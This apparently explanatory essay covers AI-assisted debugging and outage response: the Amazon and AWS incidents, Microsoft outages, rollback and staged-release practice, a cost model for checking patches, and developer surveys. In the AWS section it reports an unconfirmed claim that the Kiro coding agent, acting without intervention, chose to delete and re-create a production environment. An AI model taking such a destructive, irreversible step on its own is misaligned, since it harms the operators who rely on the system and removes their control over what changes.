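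Amazon acknowledges that an engineer acted on wrong advice from an AI tool and that this contributed to an incident, but it doesn't say which one. The incidents varied in length and severity, and the published accounts don't establish that this was the six-hour outage, although some coverage treats it as such.

Other parts of the dispute may be partly about wording. An engineer who types in a change that a model suggested has made an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code, so the briefing note and Amazon's denial could both be accurate on that point. They are harder to reconcile on the number of incidents, although the note covered several months and Amazon's statement covers about a week. The deletion is weak evidence either way, because someone may have removed the line for being embarrassing or for being incorrect. The sign-off rule could have been a proposal that Amazon dropped,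 or a practice in one part of the company, but nobody has published a document that would settle the question.

Amazon's statement that the cause was unrelated to AI is the least convincing part of its account. By Amazon's own description, the incident required both the wrong advice and a system that let one person's error spread. Removing either would probably have prevented most of the damage. The advice was therefore relevant, even though Amazon is right that a safer system would also protect against mistakes people make without AI.

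A model can turn an old wiki page into an instruction that sounds confident and current, and the reader no longer sees the page's date or the name of a team that has since disbanded. Before acting on such advice in production, a person should ask which document it came from, check when that document was last edited, and compare at least one of its statements with the running system. If the page gives an outdated server name or time limit, the rest of the advice needs checking too.

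### When the agent makes the change itself

In the retail incident, a person stood between the model and the live system, but reportedly no one did in an earlier incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report, based on four unnamed people, about a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. One of the four said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, resolve an issue without intervention. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds the newspaper's claim that Kiro chose to "delete and re-create the environment".

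Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a role with the wrong access permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident entirely false. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said Kiro by default asks for authorization before taking any action.

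Both accounts could be true here as well. An agent may choose a destructive step, and the permissions may have allowed it to go through. Amazon didn't say in its reply whether Kiro deleted anything, so the central claim still rests on unnamed sources.

The right safeguards depend on whether the model gives advice or acts on its own. Someone who receives advice can check it before using it, but may not. An agent with production access may act before anyone can check, so its permissions have to limit what it can do. For example, it could be allowed to read logs and settings freely, required to get a person's approval for each change, and blocked from deleting data. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access. A reviewer can help with both bad advice and an agent's mistaken actions, but approval requests lose much of their value if people approve dozens of them without reading.

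### Using a model during an outage

Advice is hardest to check during an outage, which is also when a model's speed is most useful. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at QCon London, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, described using models to respond to real incidents. He considers the models superhuman at going through logs and traces, but says that they still struggle to tell cause from correlation when looking for a root cause, and that automated systems can't yet replace human judgement. This is one engineer's experience and not a measurement, and newer models may do better. But as an Anthropic employee, he has little reason to exaggerate the models' weaknesses.

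Outages produce many misleading correlations. Errors, memory use, waiting requests and the load on each server may all rise within a few minutes, and any of them can look like the cause of the others. People misread these correlations too. In the Microsoft outage, some servers dropped out and the rest took over their traffic, which put them under unusually heavy load. Engineers took about three hours to rule out overall traffic as the cause.

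If each server's load has doubled and total traffic hasn't changed, about half the servers are missing. Someone who saw only the load on one server might reasonably have concluded that too many customers were connecting. A model can find both numbers in seconds, but someone has to think to ask for total traffic.

Asking what changed recently is usually a good start, and a model can quickly list the latest releases, settings changes and maintenance work. In November, that list would have included the Teams move and the missing servers, which did contribute, but probably not an update from July. So it makes sense to ask separately which conditions triggered the failure and which fault made them harmful.

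Changing one thing on one server and leaving a similar server alone is a stronger way to separate cause from correlation. Both servers need normal traffic during the comparison. Microsoft's restarted servers recovered but stopped responding again once they received traffic, so a restart tested on an idle server would have looked like a successful fix.

Coordination was also a problem. According to Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026), engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats and struggled to keep track of hypotheses and decisions because the diagnostic data was scattered across separate systems. Over 24 hours, that is almost eight messages a minute. Microsoft now plans to use AI agents to help engineers diagnose problems faster. The agents could help a lot with gathering the data, but they could also add to the confusion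 by quickly suggesting many plausible causes. A single shared list of hypotheses, showing the evidence for and against each one and who is testing it, would limit this.

Palcuie's talk also discussed using models in on-call work without eroding people's expertise. People who kept handing their errors to a model scored worst on Shen and Tamkin's quiz, which suggests that losing expertise is a reasonable worry. A team can let the model lead on minor faults during working hours and still have people diagnose some of them alone, so that they have practice for when the model is wrong at night.

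### Restoring service before finding the cause

A sensible procedure for a live failure has five steps:

1. Save the logs and current settings, then restore service by the safest known route.
2. Prefer steps that someone can undo, and write down how to undo each one before taking it.
3. Release any new fix to a small share of users or machines first.
4. Decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback, meaning a return to the previous version.
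5. Go back to the root cause once the service is stable, even if nobody is still complaining.

The first step, returning to a version that worked yesterday, is one of the clearest cases where it is reasonable to act without full understanding. Engineers can do it before diagnosing the fault, as long as they have some reason to think the latest change is to blame and are confident that the old version can still handle today's data. If it works, customers have their service back while someone investigates.

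Microsoft did this in an earlier outage of its Azure cloud platform. CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* describes how engineers blocked further configuration changes to stop a faulty configuration from spreading, then gradually redeployed the last one known to be good. Even with a known-good version, recovery took more than six hours from the start of the redeployment.

Older changes are harder to undo. In November 2026, Microsoft's normal rollback tools and feature flags (switches that turn new code on or off) couldn't quickly undo a change from July, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), they began releasing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage started. They brought servers back in batches because waiting traffic had been overwhelming each one as it restarted. Keeping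 a tested off switch for several months after a risky fix would make the fix easier to undo, but would mean maintaining some extra code.

The first step is to save evidence, because a restart can erase it. If there is spare capacity, one failing machine can be taken out of service but left running so that someone can examine it later. It is usually worth delaying recovery by a few minutes to copy logs, but usually not by an hour to investigate during a full outage.

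Reversibility is also a good test of a model's suggested command when people are working under pressure. Redirecting traffic, turning off a feature or adding a server is normally easy to undo, but deleting and rebuilding an environment isn't unless someone has recently checked that the backup works. If a model suggests both kinds of step, the reversible one should usually come first, even when the model seems more confident about the other.

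### Releasing a fix in stages

Once the service is running again, a staged release limits how many people a wrong fix can harm. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* quotes Microsoft's description of its usual process, in which a change goes first to a test group with no customer data, then to Microsoft's own users, and finally to customers, in five rings over several days. In the outage the article covers, a hidden defect in the release system sent a change to all the rings at once. It is therefore worth confirming which machines have the new version before relying on the stages.

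The first stage of a rollout must run long enough for the fault to appear. If the fault affects one request in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A busy website might send that many to 1% of its servers within minutes, but a small company's internal tool might need months.

Faults that depend on load or on rare events can pass through every stage, as happened with the July update. Suppose a company runs the heating controller from the earlier example in 200 buildings and picks four of them for a one-week trial of the patch that returns 0 degrees. If each building loses its sensor feed about once a year, the trial has only about a 7% chance of including such a loss. The company would learn much more by deliberately disconnecting the feed in one building, with someone there to switch the boiler off.

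The company should write its rollback triggers before the trial begins, because people who have just spent a night on a repair will find reasons to call an odd reading harmless. They might look like this:

| What to watch | Roll back if | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor temperature | Any patched controller reports exactly 0 degrees | A missing reading that looks like a real one |
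| Boiler | It runs for an hour while the outdoor temperature is above 20 degrees | A controller acting on a wrong number |
| Contact with the controller | Nothing arrives for ten minutes | A new crash |
| Daily fuel use | Patched buildings use 10% more than similar unpatched ones | A side effect that nobody thought of |

Only the third trigger detects a crash. The others check whether the system is still doing its job, which the patched Vendetect wasn't. Patched buildings are compared with unpatched ones because fuel use also changes with the weather. Someone with a single server has no comparison group, but can often run the old and new versions side by side on copies of the same requests, as long as the new one can't send messages or write to the real data.

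Staging takes time, which is a real objection when the fix is urgent. In one of the memos that Reuters saw, a Microsoft executive complained that an urgent fix in another recent incident had taken five to six days to reach all its servers, and said that the most urgent security fixes should take an hour. An hour can reveal a frequent fault on a busy service, but it can't cover both the morning peak and the overnight maintenance. A one-hour rollout therefore seems best suited to rollbacks and small changes with a working off switch. When attackers are already using a serious vulnerability, the risk of waiting may still exceed the risk of a bad patch.

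### Going back to the root cause

After a successful rollback, the fault the team set out to fix may still be there. Microsoft's July update repaired an earlier problem, so restoring the old code presumably brought that problem back unless engineers had dealt with it another way. A workaround should be labeled as one and given a named owner and a review date. Otherwise the next person or model to read the code may mistake it for the intended design.

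The first explanation of an incident should stay provisional too. In its preliminary report, Microsoft attributed the missing 14% of server capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before. In its final report, five days later, it attributed the loss to planned maintenance. Both explanations may refer to the same event, but they suggest different follow-up. An unexpected fault needs a repair, whereas planned maintenance may only need a different schedule or a check on how much traffic the remaining servers can carry.

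## What an unverified fix costs and when checking pays

Someone who reproduced the fault, tested the explanation and released in stages for every small fix would get little else done. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how likely the fix is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong fix would do, and how good the check is at finding mistakes.

### The costs of a wrong fix

A plausible but wrong patch can cost time in several ways. Most of them apply to the heating controller that treats a lost sensor as 0 degrees:

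- The original fault remains. The sensor feed is still down.
- A new fault appears. The boiler runs in warm weather.
- The evidence disappears. No crash alerts anyone to the lost feed.
- The patch misleads the next investigator. If a tenant complains about the heat, a commit message such as "Fixed sensor crash" is a reason to look somewhere other than the sensors.
- Other people spend time on it. Vendetect's developer had to test Claude's patch before he could look for the real cause.

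The person who accepts the patch often doesn't bear these consequences. Someone who skips a two-hour check saves two hours, while a colleague may lose a week, so people who consider only their own time will check too little. Holding them accountable shifts some of the consequences back to them, but it can also be demanding. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), a participant who felt accountable for AI output went through it "line by line" and said that AI hadn't eased the mental load.

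The loss also depends on how long a mistake goes unnoticed. If a wrong patch wastes half an hour a day, the total loss is half an hour if somebody notices the next day and 30 hours if nobody notices for 60 working days. A patch that would fail with a visible error is therefore much safer than one that could return a wrong number without an error, even if both are equally likely to be wrong.

### A simple model of checking

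Suppose a patch is right with probability p, and a wrong one costs L hours if nobody catches it. A check takes v hours and catches a share d of wrong patches. The expected costs are

without checking: (1 − p)L

with checking: v + (1 − p)(1 − d)L.

Checking pays when the second is smaller than the first, which means

(1 − p) × d × L > v.

L is the extra cost of finding the mistake later instead of during the check. It leaves out the work of making a correct repair, because somebody has to do that either way.

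In an earlier example, a patch that passed ordinary tests had a probability p = 0.8 of being right. If a check takes two hours and catches 70% of wrong patches, it saves time on average only when a wrong patch would waste more than 2 / (0.2 × 0.7), or about 14 hours. For a wrong patch that would waste 40 hours, the expected time lost is 8 hours without the check and 4.4 with it, including the time spent checking. For one that would waste only 5 hours, it is 1 hour without the check and 2.3 with it.

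The table gives the break-even loss for this check and two others, with invented but plausible catch rates:

| Chance that the patch is right | 10-minute check, catches 40% | 2-hour check, catches 70% | 8-hour check, catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 hours | 6 hours | 18 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 14 hours | 44 hours |
| 95% | 8 hours | 57 hours | 178 hours |
| 99% | 42 hours | 286 hours | 889 hours |

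A rough range for these numbers is often enough, since nobody debugging an unfamiliar system knows them precisely. If a wrong patch to a billing program could waste 50 to 500 hours, the two-hour check is worth doing at p = 0.8 throughout that range.

It usually makes sense to do the quick check first. If the patch passes the ten-minute check, the chance that it is right rises from 80% to about 87%, and the break-even loss for the two-hour check rises from 14 hours to about 22. The 22-hour figure assumes that the longer check still catches 70% of the remaining mistakes, which is optimistic because mistakes that survive one check are often harder to find with the next.

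A check that couldn't expose the likely mistake has a d of about zero, so you spend v and gain nothing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, many of the participants who missed defects had spent their time on checks like this.

Checks can also reject good patches. If a check wrongly rejects a share f of correct patches, and each false alarm costs c hours, it pays only when

(1 − p) × d × L > v + p × f × c.

This matters most when people check patches by reading them. If they judged patches as well as the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study judged assertions, and 80 of 100 patches were right, they would reject about 10 wrong patches and 21 right ones. Since most of the rejected patches would be good, it is better to test a patch that looks doubtful than to discard it.

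Larger patches are probably riskier, because they take longer to check and are harder to undo. DX's *AI in engineering Q2 2026 benchmarks* (2026) reports that the average pull request grew from 42 to 72 lines, and warns that reviewers are more likely to approve large ones without proper scrutiny. DX sells tools that measure developers' productivity, but He and colleagues found similar growth at one company.

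### Rare disasters and lasting knowledge

The break-even calculation uses the average loss from a wrong patch, but people tend to think of the typical loss. Suppose 99 of every 100 wrong patches waste 5 hours each and the other wastes 5,000. The typical loss is 5 hours, well below the break-even point of 14, but the average is about 55 hours, so the two-hour check is worth doing.

That is true only if the check catches the disastrous mistake as often as the ordinary ones. If it catches 70% of the ordinary mistakes and never the disastrous one, it saves about 0.7 hours per patch and isn't worth spending two hours on. For software where a bad patch could destroy data or harm somebody, people should choose checks according to which mistake would be worst, even if another is more likely. An average is also a poor guide for anyone who couldn't survive the worst case. A small company that would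 go bankrupt if it lost its customer records shouldn't accept that risk just to save a few hours on average.

The model also leaves out what people learn while checking. At L = 5, the two-hour check saves 0.7 hours on the current patch, so it is worth doing if the knowledge saves at least 1.3 hours later. That is quite likely for someone who will maintain the program for years, but unlikely for someone who will never open it again.

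The programmer Willison (2026) makes a similar distinction. He thinks it is enough to try out some new features, guess how they work and glance at the code to confirm. But if developers no longer understand the core of an application, they can't reason confidently about it, which makes new features harder to plan and eventually slows the work down. Willison calls this "cognitive debt". It builds up over many patches, so someone who judges each patch separately can easily miss it.

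### Verification load

Two hours of checking may also leave a person too tired to do the next check well. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this burden in *When Help Hurts*, presented at the human–computer interaction conference CHI. They had 60 participants work on three Python tasks and compared working without AI with three ways of using the same model: in-code suggestions, a chat window, and structured prompting.

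AI reduced people's workload, made them faster and improved the correctness of their code. But their stress and fatigue rose during the tasks. Part of the rise was accounted for by verification load, a measure that combines failures, the time until the code first compiled, how much people reworked the code, and how often they paused or switched.

The result is reasonable evidence, but not proof, that checking a model's work is tiring. The researchers could control how people used AI, but not how much verification load each person had. Someone struggling with a task will probably fail more often, pause more and feel more tired, even if checking isn't what tires them. Most of the evidence also comes from a single session of small tasks, in which participants couldn't give the model the context of a larger codebase. Debugging an unfamiliar system might well be more tiring, because it is less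 clear what the right answer looks like.

Fatigue makes later checks slower and less effective. *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026) warns that organisations that look only at short-term productivity may let problems build up and see more mistakes and burnout. A person with ten fixes to apply in a day should therefore probably start by checking the one where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm, instead of checking all ten equally.

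People already adjust how much they check. The students in the experiment by White and colleagues said they compared Gemini's explanations with their own reading when the code was complex, but trusted them directly when it was simple. This makes sense because simple code is less likely to contain a mistake, but a mistake in it can still do a lot of damage. For example, the function that averages the temperatures has only one substantive line.

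### METR's productivity trials

Timing developers as they work is a useful way to test whether they can judge how much time AI saves them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks in mature projects where they had worked for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether developers could use AI on each task. The main tools were the Cursor code editor and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

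Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before the trial, the developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

The slowdown METR measured is now mostly of historical interest. The models are obsolete, and the developers knew their projects unusually well, so they had less to gain from a model than a newcomer would. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial, gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and found that AI significantly shortened the time they spent on it. METR's developers also misjudged how AI affected their speed, and that finding is probably more durable, because better models don't obviously make people better at judging their own time.

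METR (2026) tried to update the result with an experiment that began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. A negative number means that AI saved time:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| The 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| The 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

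Both newer intervals include zero, and METR calls the data an unreliable signal. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the experiment missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

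METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, and that its new estimates are likely too low. That seems right, but neither trial shows whether an unverified fix is worth accepting. Both measured how long developers took to complete a task, so a defect that took someone a week to resolve three months later wouldn't appear in the results.

### What developers report

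The *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is one of the largest sources of developers' own views, with 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Anyone can take the survey, and Stack Overflow promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so the respondents aren't a random sample of developers (Our World in Data, 2026).

| How far respondents trust AI output | Share |
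|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four groups with some trust and reports that 87% trust AI, up from 31% the year before. The comparison is weak evidence that trust grew, because the 87% includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks. The individual answers are more informative, since they show that most respondents' trust depends on the stakes or on how easily they can check, which is roughly the policy that follows from the model.

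According to the company's blog post *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 61% of developers who work with AI use it for debugging, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Developers may be avoiding AI where mistakes do more damage, although many of them probably don't run live systems.

Two published summaries of the 2025 Stack Overflow survey disagree about how many respondents spent extra time debugging AI-generated code. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 66% complained of AI solutions that were almost right and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) swaps the two percentages. ADTmag's version is probably correct, since it quotes the wording of the survey's answers. Either way, at least 45% reported spending extra time fixing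 AI code, but the figures don't show how much, or whether it was more than the time they had saved writing the code.

Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, asked developers how effective AI was for tasks they had used it for. In its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 66% rated it very or extremely effective for explaining existing code, compared with 44% for debugging. These are opinions too, but they are a small reason to give a suggested fix a lower p than an explanation.

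### Industry surveys on outages and debugging

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports much more alarming numbers from an October 2026 survey on outages. In that survey, 81% of engineering leaders said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. More relevant to debugging, 93% said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a root cause.

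InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) identifies who paid. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, a company that works on AI-powered root-cause analysis and so benefits if customers think that diagnosis is a growing problem. Other surveys from 2026 have similar sponsors:

| Who paid | What the company sells | Whom the survey asked | One result |
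|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Debugging and root-cause analysis | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, mission-critical software | Engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code |
| Lightrun | Debugging tools for live software | 200 operations leaders at large companies in the US, UK and EU | 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production |
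| Atlassian | Software for managing development work | Developers and engineering leaders | The share of developers who save ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year |

The Lightrun figures come from Knowles (2026), *AI code still needs production debugging, report finds*, and the Atlassian figures come from InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). A sponsor's interest can affect which questions a survey includes and which answers the company publicises, even when the numbers are accurate.

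Undo's 81% is a poor measure of the risk of each change because it is the share of organisations with at least one incident. The 93% has the same weakness. If one AI-assisted change in 1,000 caused an incident, a company that made 1,700 such changes in six months would have about an 82% chance of at least one. Many large companies make far more changes than that, so the risk per change could be even lower.

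These surveys also can't show that AI caused the problems. Large companies had outages before AI, and a leader who says an incident was "linked" to AI is giving an opinion about what would have happened without it. Undo's debugging hours also lack a pre-AI baseline. If engineers used to spend 17 hours writing code and 17 debugging it, and AI cut the writing to 10, debugging would take up a larger share of the total even though it was no harder.

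People also find it hard to give accurate numbers. In a survey report, METR (2026) names this as the most serious problem with surveys. Few operations leaders, for example, can know what percentage of their AI-generated code somebody had to debug by hand. Good news needs the same caution, because Atlassian's respondents may be saving less time than a year ago, or they may have forgotten how long the work took before.

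Records of what happened avoid some of these problems. Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) analyses two years of data from 22,000 developers and reports that bugs, incidents and rework are rising. But Faros AI is also a vendor, and the rise could come from worse code, more code or other changes at the same companies. A company could produce better evidence by introducing AI tools to randomly chosen teams first and having investigators determine the cause of each incident without knowing which teams had the tools.

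### Accepting a fix without fully understanding it

These surveys can't provide a general value for p or L, so the decision depends on the particular fix. Sometimes it is clearly better to accept a fix that nobody fully understands. Suppose a script that sorts copies of someone's photos stops working, and a strong model suggests a patch that makes it run again. If the patch has a 95% chance of being right and a mistake would waste an hour, the two-hour check would save about two minutes on average. It makes more sense to look at the sorted photos and skip the longer check.

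Skipping a further check is reasonable when the stakes are low, the patch is easy to reverse, the model is strong, and the tests are good. The first two limit L, the time lost if the patch is wrong, while the last two raise p, the chance that it is right, and these effects reinforce each other. If a model's patches are right 90% of the time and the tests stop three-quarters of the wrong ones, about 97% of the patches that pass are right. A two-hour check that catches 70% of the remaining mistakes then saves time on average only if a wrong patch would lose more than about 106 hours, or over two and a half working weeks.

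Urgency can strengthen the case for applying a fix before checking it. If a team loses ten hours of work for every hour an outage lasts, a two-hour check before applying the fix takes up 22 hours of work, two for the check and 20 lost to the outage. At p = 0.8, that raises the break-even loss from 14 hours to about 157. When the fix is easy to undo, the team can apply it first and check it afterwards, which avoids most of that delay.

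Fully understanding the code is also a less reliable safeguard than it seems. In Yin and colleagues' sample, most of the wrong operating-system fixes came from people who had worked on the same files before. Two hours spent on a well-chosen test may well prevent more harm than the same time spent trying to understand every line.

Programmers can rely on compilers and libraries they don't understand partly because many other people use those tools and report mistakes. A patch that a model has just written has only one user, who may not know what correct output looks like.

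A newcomer's main difficulty is that they may misjudge the stakes. A mistake in a small analysis tool like Vendetect, for example, might seem minor until somebody relies on its empty report. Easy reversal doesn't help then, because nobody undoes a patch that seems to work. Before accepting a fix on these grounds, a person should be able to say how they would notice that it was wrong. If they can't, they should assume that a mistake could last for months and estimate L accordingly.

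Someone who accepts a fix without understanding it can still help the next person who investigates the fault. A commit message such as "Stops the crash on empty readings; cause not confirmed" takes seconds to write, and saving the original error and input with it takes a few minutes. If the fault comes back in another form, whoever looks into it will have the evidence and will know that nobody has ruled out any causes.
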